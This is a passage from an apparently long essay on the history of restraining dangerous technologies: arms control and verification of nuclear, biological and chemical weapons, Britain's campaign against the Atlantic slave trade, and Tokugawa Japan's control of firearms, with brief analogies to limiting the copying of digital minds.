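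China makes a new agreement harder to design. It has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. If it reached 1,000 by 2030, it would still have about a quarter as many usable warheads as either Russia or the United States has now. Equal limits would therefore either let China expand its arsenal or require enormous cuts from the other two, while unequal limits would commit China by treaty to a smaller arsenal than theirs. American advocates of a larger arsenal cite China's expansion, and SIPRI expects both American and Russian deployments to rise.

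Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held their first three-way discussion of nuclear weapons on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, China. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but "woefully insufficient", because the same countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. No negotiations on new limits have begun.

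The NPT is under strain too. Its members meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional dispute.

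The treaty remains in force without a final document, and most members still support it. The larger danger is that the nuclear powers are neglecting their commitment to pursue disarmament. The number of warheads available for military use rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads.

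### Restraint, deterrence or luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, treats why this is so as the central question in the study of nuclear weapons, and historians still disagree about the answer.

Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, explains much of the caution between nuclear powers. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both countries took steps to keep the fighting from escalating. Fear of direct retaliation does less to explain why the United States never used nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none of its own but did have nuclear-armed friends. Quester believes a taboo has grown up around using nuclear weapons, and that it will get stronger the longer nobody uses them. Arms treaties may have helped by making each side's forces more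 predictable, but they left each side able to destroy the other.

Luck mattered too. On 9 November 1979, screens at three American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the radar stations and satellites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert after about six minutes. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar caused more false alarms.

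The 1979 alarm is evidence of good design as well as luck, since the officers had independent sensors to consult and used them. It also came at a fairly calm time. During a crisis, with missiles expected and only minutes to decide, they might have believed the screens more readily.

The long peace can't settle how large a part luck played. Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been the same every year since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949. If p is that chance, the probability of getting through 77 years without one is

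(1 − p)^77

The probability of this record is 93 per cent if the annual risk p is 0.1 per cent, 46 per cent if p is 1 per cent, and 2 per cent if p is 5 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk as high as 5 per cent, but it would be unsurprising if the risk were 1 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a thousand years would be about one in 23,000.

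## Biological and chemical weapons

Most of the nuclear powers promised decades ago to give up biological and chemical weapons, though they have never agreed to give up their nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both forbid members to develop, make or keep these weapons. The main difference is that the chemical convention has a permanent staff of inspectors and the biological one does not.

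### The Soviet programme

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological and chemical weapons in war but let countries keep them. In November 1969 the United States announced it was ending its biological weapons programme, and Britain proposed a treaty. Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft banned research and provided for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they settled the final text. A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter with that government or complain to the UN Security Council.

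The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention banning such weapons. The work continued at 40 to 50 sites, some run by ministries and others by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a secret military laboratory. The government blamed tainted meat, and the convention gave no one the right to inspect the site.

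The scale of the programme stayed secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. British and American officials then privately pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo records show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to shut it down, but he kept the officers who had run it. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to British and American visitors, then stalled the talks on arranging the visits until they ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

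Soviet leaders may have thought that the Americans were cheating too. For more than a year after the 1969 announcement, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council did not know about this. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the Soviet Union probably made more of one weapon because it wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. But Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, doubts that the deception influenced the decision to break the treaty. Inspectors with access to American laboratories could at least have shown Moscow that the story was false.

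### Why the inspection plan collapsed

The discovery of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes led governments to try to add inspections to the convention. They negotiated from 1995 to 2001 and produced a draft protocol of more than 200 pages, under which members would declare certain sites and accept visits to some of them. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes would make it acceptable.

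Mahley's statement appears in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). He argued that the visits would find almost nothing. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see only a few of them, and most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat. He also thought that visits would put commercial secrets and secrets about American defences against germ attack at risk. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful and complete information.

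In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger quote an official who said the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the draft. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated President Clinton's biological weapons policy, said his administration would have embraced the draft. Clinton's officials had accepted that a protocol could not prove compliance, but expected greater openness to deter some violations. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the American decision a huge mistake.

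Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because every country had to agree and some wanted to weaken the convention. Russia first proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could order an investigation. It later proposed to exclude evidence from defectors, who had exposed the Soviet programme. It also asked for definitions of more than a dozen terms, and a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it did not understand the terms. Iran and several other countries demanded an end to the export controls that kept sensitive equipment from them. Ward gives good reasons to think a strong protocol could not have been agreed. We do not know whether Russia and Iran would eventually have accepted a modest one, because the American rejection ended the talks first.

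Members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By late August 2026 they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador, warned that the process could collapse if they did not finish.

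The group's last five-day session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, reminded delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. Even if delegates agreed to the full draft, no inspectors would be sent out, because it only describes what further discussions of verification might cover. The next review conference is due in 2027.

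### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created a permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare any chemical weapons they have and the plants that made them, and inspectors watch the destruction of both. Inspectors also routinely visit ordinary chemical factories that could switch to making weapons. A member that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

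When Mahley rejected the biological protocol, he explained why inspections suit chemical weapons better. The main ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Members can list these plants for regular inspection, so an unlisted plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work, which makes a complete list nearly impossible.

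Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017. The United States, the last to finish, destroyed its final declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, according to OPCW (2023). This was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. The total covers only the weapons that governments admitted to having, and The Journal mentions suspicions that some states keep secret reserves.

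Syria kept some chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But NDTV reports that the OPCW has since blamed Syria for chemical attacks during its civil war. In one, in April 2018, a government helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Douma and killed 43 people.

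In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end an investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, which the OPCW ran jointly with the UN. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right to vote, a mild penalty for gassing civilians. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors to look for the chemical weapons it had hidden.

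Russia is probably a violator too. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, a nerve agent nearly killed a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed which nerve agent it was, and Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Inspectors have been much better at confirming that governments destroy the weapons they declare than at finding hidden ones. Even so, the OPCW was questioning Syria's declaration within a year of receiving it. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect before a defector revealed its size.

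### Seeing enough without seeing too much

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Unrestricted inspections could remove the fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments refuse them because inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy.

In their model, one state might secretly try to build a weapon while another watches. If we ignore a small discount for the future, the first state keeps the agreement when

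(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it got caught. The left side is what the state risks by cheating. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheating state loses if the other state learns of the attempt. The other state always learns of a successful attempt and detects a failed one with probability τ.

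Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, the weapon is worth 60 and the agreement is worth 10. The temptation is then 5 and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so τ must be at least 44 per cent for the loss to match the temptation.

A state can safely give inspectors only limited access. Inspections good enough to detect 44 per cent of failed attempts might also reveal where its defences are weak. If the inspecting state could then gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement, the inspected state would be foolish to let the inspectors in. If the most access it can safely allow would detect only 30 per cent of failed attempts, there will be no agreement, although both states would be better off with one.

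Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to presidential palaces and to the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

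The great powers had more success limiting battleships in 1922 because they could check compliance without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could follow its progress. The same powers failed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared its forces were.

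Governments can also use security as an excuse to refuse inspections. When Soviet leaders examined their generals' objections to missile inspections in the 1980s, they decided that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Agreement became easier after that.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the argument to technologies with civilian uses. Chemical weapons work can look like ordinary industry, but only specialised military units handled the weapons, so inspectors learned little about a country's other forces. Inspections threatened chemical companies more, and the companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. Biotechnology is just as hard to tell apart from weapons work and is used much more widely. Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone", where inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much.

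The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case for Coe and Vaynman's theory because governments did agree to it. Coe and Vaynman count it in their favour because it lacks working verification, but a theory that gains support both when talks fail and when they produce a treaty is hard to refute. Mahley's objection also went further than their model, in which enough access always exposes cheating. If Mahley was right that no amount of access would be enough for biology, even an inspector who kept every secret could not verify the ban.

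### Did states want these weapons?

States may have given up germ weapons and gas simply because they had little use for them. The United States ended its biological programme before there was a treaty and without asking for anything in return. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. VOA describes the chemical stockpile it later destroyed as obsolete. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas during the Second World War but never used it against each other in battle.

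This explanation works less well for other countries. Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used it on rebels and civilians who had little protection and could not retaliate in kind. The Soviet leadership valued biological weapons enough to run an enormous illegal programme for decades.

Coe and Vaynman's formula allows for both explanations, because a weapon's usefulness is part of G. If the weapon in the example were worth 20 instead of 60, the temptation to cheat would fall from 5 to 1, and the state would keep the agreement even if nobody could detect a failed attempt. A ban without inspectors can therefore hold among states that hardly want the weapon but fail with a state that wants it, as the biological convention did with the Soviet Union. CBW Events (2026) gives the convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread,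 but weak demand was probably a large part of the reason too.

### Limits on what computers run

Copying digital minds would be at least as hard to police as making biological weapons, and many more states would want to do it. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels. Checking for copied minds would mean looking inside computers, where an inspector might also see military plans or trade secrets. The gain from cheating would be large, so the weak checks that most states were willing to accept for biological weapons would not be enough.

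Bostrom and Shulman propose a neutral digital inspector that would report only whether a state was complying, which could ease the problem. Each side would still have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the inspector, and Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt this.

Governments could also limit a physical input that is easier to inspect than the activity itself. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs requires inspections at a few large plants, while a ban on turning existing material into bombs could require them at many military bases. Similarly, counting advanced chips as they leave the factory would be easier than checking what every computer runs. But a limit on new chips would not cover the ones people already own.

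## The suppression of the Atlantic slave trade

Limits on weapons have depended on rivals agreeing to them. In the nineteenth century, however, Britain worked mostly alone to end the Atlantic slave trade, which was profitable and which most of its rivals wanted to continue. The trade resembled the exploitation that Bostrom and Shulman fear for digital minds, because it made some people rich from the labour of others who had no say.

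### Britain gives up the trade

British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. A national campaign against the trade began in 1787. In 1791 and 1792 its supporters sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the country's adult men. The House of Commons passed a bill to end the trade in 1792, but the House of Lords blocked it, and the French Revolution then made the ruling class wary of any reform.

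The abolitionists changed tactics in 1806, as Martinez (2008) recounts in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*. They persuaded Parliament to ban British subjects from supplying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies, a ban that looked like a war measure. Parliament banned the whole British slave trade the following year, although slavery itself continued in British colonies until the 1830s. The United States banned slave imports from 1808 but did little to stop slavers from flying its flag.

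Britain's ban on the slave trade shifted business to other countries, as American controls on sealing later did. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

### Ships, flags and courts

During the Napoleonic Wars, the British navy also used its wartime right to search foreign ships to catch slavers. That right ended when peace came in 1815. Two years later, a British court ruled that the navy should not have seized a French slave ship, the Louis. France had agreed to ban the trade, but no treaty let Britain search French ships in peacetime.

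Britain therefore paid for some of the treaties it needed. It promised Portugal £300,000 and forgave the rest of a £600,000 loan in return for a ban on slave trading north of the equator. Spain received £400,000 and agreed to a complete ban from 1820. In 1817 and 1818, Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands signed treaties with Britain that let each side's navy search the other's merchant ships.

Special courts tried the captured ships. Britain and its treaty partner each appointed a judge and an arbitrator to each court. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose which arbitrator would decide the case, and neither side could appeal. When a court condemned a ship, it freed the captives, sold the ship and divided the money between the two governments. The naval crew that captured the ship usually received a share.

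Arbitrators often backed the judge from their own country, so the outcome of a disputed case could be close to random. But governments other than Britain's were slow to replace judges who died of tropical diseases, which left British judges in control. The British-Brazilian court in Sierra Leone heard 109 cases, and British judges decided 81 of them without a Brazilian colleague.

*International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition* emphasises that the courts could free people only if the navy had seized the ship lawfully. In 1834 the court in Sierra Leone had to release the Portuguese-flagged Maria da Gloria because the navy had caught it south of the equator. Captains carried several flags and sets of papers and used whichever offered the most protection. At first they were also safe until they had taken captives on board. Spain agreed in 1835, and Portugal in 1842, that manacles,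 planks for a slave deck or far more food and water than the crew needed could be enough to condemn a ship, even with no captives on board.

But the system had large gaps. France allowed searches from 1831, then suspended the agreement in 1845 after British seizures angered the public. The United States refused searches until 1862.

### How many people the patrols reached

Slavers landed another 2.8 million people in the Americas after 1807, most of them in Brazil and Cuba. *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) counts about 181,000 people whom navies and governments took from the slavers, roughly 6 per cent of the Africans carried off in those years. The special courts freed 84,700 of them, and British and other national courts freed most of the rest.

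The figure of 6 per cent understates the patrols' effect. Much of the trade was still legal until about 1830, and Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that counting only the illegal part would double the share. The navies also stopped many ships before they had loaded any captives. They cut short somewhat less than a quarter of the approximately 9,000 slaving voyages after 1807.

Even that did not make the trade unprofitable. A trader who lost one ship in four could break even if each of the other three earned a third more than its voyage cost. The patrols therefore worked like a tax on slaves, which planters in Brazil and Cuba were evidently willing to pay.

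### Brazil and Cuba

Britain responded by using more force. It had fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty by the mid-1840s. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a stricter treaty. Parliament authorised the same searches of Brazilian ships in 1845, when Brazil announced it would withdraw from its agreement with Britain.

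British demand for sugar was meanwhile making the problem worse. In 1846 Parliament ended the extra tax on foreign sugar, and planters in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to meet it. By the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the height of the trade in the 1780s.

In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and attacked slave depots on shore. Brazil gave in that September and began to enforce its own ban on slave imports.

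Cuba was harder to coerce because the United States was close by and might have used a crisis to seize the island. Britain first tried diplomacy. In 1840 it sent David Turnbull, a committed abolitionist, to Havana as consul to press the authorities to find and free people whom slavers had landed illegally. After a slave revolt in 1844, the authorities cracked down on free black Cubans and banned searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves. In 1858 the British navy began to stop slavers in Cuban waters but withdrew after American protests. The United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war, and Cuba banned further imports in 1867.

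Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. Martinez is more cautious, pointing out that the trade ended only when the importing countries enforced their own laws, and that British pressure was one cause among several. The timing in Brazil suggests that force mattered a great deal, because the government had promised in 1826 to end the trade but did so only after the attacks of 1850.

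### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimated that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They added up separate estimates of each kind of loss, including the cost of freeing the slaves in Britain's own colonies.

| Source of loss | Yearly share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
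| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trading, including supplies to slavers | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |

These losses add up to 1.95 per cent, but Kaufmann and Pape give the total as 1.78. The difference equals the loss of exports to West Africa, which they may have left out because it overlaps with supplies to slavers.

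About three-quarters of either total is trade that British merchants lost, and only a small part is government spending. The estimate therefore depends on how much the merchants would have earned if Britain had not acted, and on how profitably they could use their ships and money elsewhere.

About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease in West Africa. For comparison, Kaufmann and Pape calculate that between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in foreign aid that did not have to be spent on the donor's own goods.

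### Was slavery already in decline?

The losses would be much smaller if British slavery had been failing anyway, as the historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). According to Stabroek News' *The Abolition debate* (2013), he dated the decline to the 1770s and held that profits from the slave trade had helped finance the Industrial Revolution. In his view, the industrialists who then came to dominate Britain attacked slavery because it no longer served their interests.

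In *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) argued that Britain gave up a business near the height of its potential because the public demanded it. Britain's shares of the slave trade and of world sugar production were both rising when Parliament banned the trade. The British West Indies accounted for 21 per cent of Britain's overseas trade between 1803 and 1807, more than at any time before or after. They declined after the ban, which cut off their supply of slaves while their rivals kept buying them.

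A review in The New York Review of Books concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's argument, but it criticised him for not separating profits from the colonies' deeper economic weaknesses. Petley dates the planters' difficulties from the 1780s. Some planters could have been in trouble while the business as a whole was growing, so their difficulties don't show that Britain abandoned a dying trade.

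Self-interest still played a part. Once British planters could no longer import slaves, they wanted Britain to stop their foreign competitors from doing so. But by the late 1830s, when Britain stepped up the campaign, the planters had little political influence, and most other Britons could expect to pay more for sugar if it succeeded.

### Why British governments kept paying

Most Britons had thought slavery wrong since the mid-eighteenth century, but for decades hardly anyone acted on that belief. Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign mainly to Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the established Church of England. These Dissenters saw slavery as part of a corrupt order that also denied them equal rights at home. Many believed God would punish the whole country for slavery, so losing some trade seemed unimportant to them.

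Dissenters were never a majority, but elections were close enough that either main party could lose power by offending them. Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate after a reform in 1832 gave more of the middle class the vote, and the gap between the two main parties was between 4 and 16 per cent of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857. In 1841 the government proposed to let in more foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Abolitionists opposed the plan, 33 of the government's own members of parliament deserted it, and the government fell.

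Kaufmann and Pape call this arrangement a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who don't share a moral minority's aims adopt them to stay in power. But Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols, which found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

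Free-riding did not stop the campaign, partly because many British voters wanted to end the slave trade whether or not other countries helped. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that foreign opposition made some of these voters more determined. They acknowledge that their theory comes from a single case and needs testing on others.

### Forced labour after the slave trade

Many of the people the navy rescued gained only limited freedom. Officials bound many to employers as apprentices for several years, and some in Rio de Janeiro and Antigua worked in conditions close to slavery. Between 1840 and 1862 about 31,000 sailed from Sierra Leone and St Helena, almost all to Jamaica, Trinidad or British Guiana, where sugar planters wanted workers. Slavery itself remained legal in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888.

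In the twentieth century, some states forced people to work on a huge scale. Drescher calls this a "reversion" in his later history of slavery, according to The New York Review of Books. Martinez cites an estimate by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, that 12.3 million people were in forced labour or similar conditions in 2005. No country now openly defends slavery, but banning the Atlantic slave trade did not remove the profit from forced labour.

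Britain achieved all this without being a singleton. It used its naval lead more forcefully than the United States later used its nuclear monopoly, but it backed down when France or the United States objected strongly enough. It also had advantages that a power trying to stop the copying of digital minds might lack. Slavers had to spend weeks crossing an ocean that Britain's navy dominated, while a copied mind could start work on the same machine that made it.

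Britain could also afford to let its rivals profit. West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of its national income in 1805, and the rest of its economy kept growing while Brazil and Cuba took over the market. By contrast, a power that gave up copying minds might lose its main source of growth, and with it the lead it needed to coerce others.

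## Firearms and foreign contact in Tokugawa Japan

From 1603 until 1868, the Tokugawa family of shoguns, or military rulers, had authority over every other lord's army in Japan. Britain had no such authority over the countries whose slave trade it wanted to end. Within Japan, the shogunate came close to being a singleton, though it had no control over the rest of the world. Its history is a small test of whether a single authority can end an arms race, and of what happens when outsiders who never stopped competing arrive.

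### A country full of guns

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns, which use a burning cord to light the powder, to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Rival lords were then fighting for control of Japan, and within two years Japanese smiths were making copies. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, the lord of Sendai fielded 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers. Eight years later, in the last great civil war, he fielded 1,200 gunners, 850 spearmen and 200 archers.

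Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified Japan, ordered farmers in 1588 to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. According to the translation in Samurai Revolution's *The Haitōrei Edict*, he feared that armed farmers would withhold rent and start uprisings, and he promised to turn the metal into nails and bolts for a giant Buddha. In practice, his collectors mostly wanted swords. A list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) draws on Japanese historians who think the main purpose was to distinguish warriors from farmers. Farmers could still keep guns to shoot boars and other animals that ate their crops.

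### Keeping the lords too weak to fight

Hideyoshi died in 1598. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600 and became shogun in 1603. He let the lords, including many who had fought against him, keep their lands and soldiers, so he and his successors had to make sure none of them could prepare for another war.

In 1607 the shogunate required gunsmiths to move to Nagahama and get approval from its officials in Edo (now Tokyo) for every order. It later paid them a salary even when they made no guns, which gave them less reason to sell guns in secret.

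The shogunate banned the lords from building new castles and required permission for repairs. The best-known offender in Tabi Samurai Japan's *Samurai laws (1/2)* is Fukushima Masanori, who lost the large domain of Hiroshima in 1619 after repairing his castle without permission. The shogunate also banned ships over 500 koku, or roughly 75 tonnes of rice, first for the western lords in 1609 and then for all lords in 1635. Tabi Samurai Japan's *Samurai laws (2/2)* explains that officials exempted merchant ships in 1638 because the aim was to stop the lords from building navies.

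From 1635 the lords also had to spend every other year in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. They paid for two households and for long processions between them, which left less money for soldiers.

Foreign trade could have undone all this by giving a hostile lord a private supply of guns. Between 1633 and 1639 the shogunate sent its officials in Nagasaki a series of orders, translated in *Regulating Foreign Relations* (Vaporis 2012). The orders imposed the death penalty on any Japanese person who went abroad or came home after living abroad. The last order banned Portuguese ships, whose crews had been smuggling in Catholic missionaries, and made beheading the penalty. From 1641 the Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade, and only on a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour.

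Historians later called these orders the "closed country" edicts. Vaporis thinks the name is misleading, because Japan kept trading with China and Korea, and this trade grew after the Portuguese left. The shogunate wanted to decide who traded and with whom.

### Perrin's story

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth, argued that Japan had chosen to abandon an advanced weapon for a more primitive one. According to *A Giant Step Back*, a review of the book by the historian Watt (1979), Perrin's main reason was that samurai, the hereditary warriors, had spent their lives mastering the sword and hated to see quickly trained peasants shoot them down. Perrin also thought that Japan could safely put its guns away because foreigners considered it too strong to invade. Nobody formally banned guns, but the shogunate ordered fewer and fewer, and after 1637, in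 Perrin's account, the Japanese hardly used them for two centuries.

Perrin had fought in the Korean War, and he wrote with nuclear weapons in mind. The Nippon Foundation quotes his hope that Japan's experiment would be "a model for the whole world". He reasoned that if one country could give up guns, it is possible to control a technology that already exists.

### The guns in the villages

Japanese historians have rejected much of this account since the 1980s. Enomoto cites 1687 records from the Matsumoto domain, where villagers had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, in the south, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. A common estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns for the whole country is based on the number of samurai, so the true number could be much higher.

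The historian David Howell found the same thing in the countryside around Edo. Officials counted 100 guns in the village of Sanbagawa in 1839. For most of the period, people regarded village guns as farm tools for use against animals, not people.

The most awkward episode for Perrin's account happened just when he thought guns began to disappear. In 1637 thousands of peasants, many of them Christians, rebelled in the south-west, and the government needed an army of about 120,000 to defeat them. The local lord then took 324 guns from the surviving rebels. In 1639 a new lord chosen by the shogunate returned the guns.

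Samurai kept their guns too. They turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools and secret manuals, carried guns in processions and passed them down as heirlooms. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how the same weapon could be a tool or a badge of rank, depending on its owner.

War nearly disappeared in Tokugawa Japan, and gun-making declined. Historians disagree about whether peace or the shogunate's controls caused the decline. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, quotes both sides. Conrad Totman thought that "guns went out of style because war ended". Alexander Astroth replied that the shogunate deliberately ended the industry.

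Output figures from Sakai, another gun-making town, partly support each of them. Its smiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, half a century after the last civil war. Peace alone evidently did not end demand, since licensed farmers were still buying guns. Output had dropped to 500 a year or less by around 1700, and the steepest falls came after officials tightened the licensing rules. But some of the lost production had only moved elsewhere. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gun-making and set up his own works, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT).

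Peace and the controls probably supported each other. A lord could let his arsenal age as long as he believed his neighbours were doing the same, and the controls made it hard for them to rearm on a large scale without anyone noticing.

### Why villagers didn't shoot each other

Villages still quarrelled over land and water. In 1610 the shogunate announced that it would destroy the whole village if villagers used bows, spears or guns in these disputes. Enomoto mentions villages that had hundreds of weapons but did not use them for fear of this punishment.

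Lords and villagers also had an unwritten understanding that they would not shoot at each other during protests. Peasants who marched to demand lower taxes sometimes brought guns, but they fired them as signals. A lord who broke the understanding risked losing his standing with the people who paid his taxes.

Villagers did most of the daily supervision themselves, much as the fishers of Alanya did. A villager needed his neighbours' approval to keep a gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish. The system weakened in the early nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some joined armed gangs. Inspectors who searched the region around Edo in the late 1830s found hidden guns in 498 villages.

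The shogunate could overlook a good deal of this, because a hidden gun, unlike a hidden digital mind, cannot copy itself.

### Two centuries with the same gun

Perrin was more accurate about technology. Flintlocks, which make their own spark and need no burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but the Japanese treated them as curiosities and never made them in quantity. The matchlock remained Japan's standard gun for about three centuries. Gunsmiths made barrels lighter and decorated them, but a soldier from 1600 would have known how to use almost any gun in Japan in 1840.

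For most of that time the lag mattered less than it might seem, because European armies also fought with smoothbore muskets until the middle of the nineteenth century, and these were inaccurate beyond about 100 yards. Then the gap widened within a few decades. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, reproduces the results of a trial in which 20 men fired at a target 6 feet high and 20 feet wide. At 400 yards they hit it with 4.5 per cent of their musket shots and 52.5 per cent of their shots from the new Minié rifles.

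### After Perry

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Edo Bay with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Officials had worried about Western power since Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, but they had done little about it. The shogunate signed a treaty with the United States in 1854 and a full commercial treaty in 1858.

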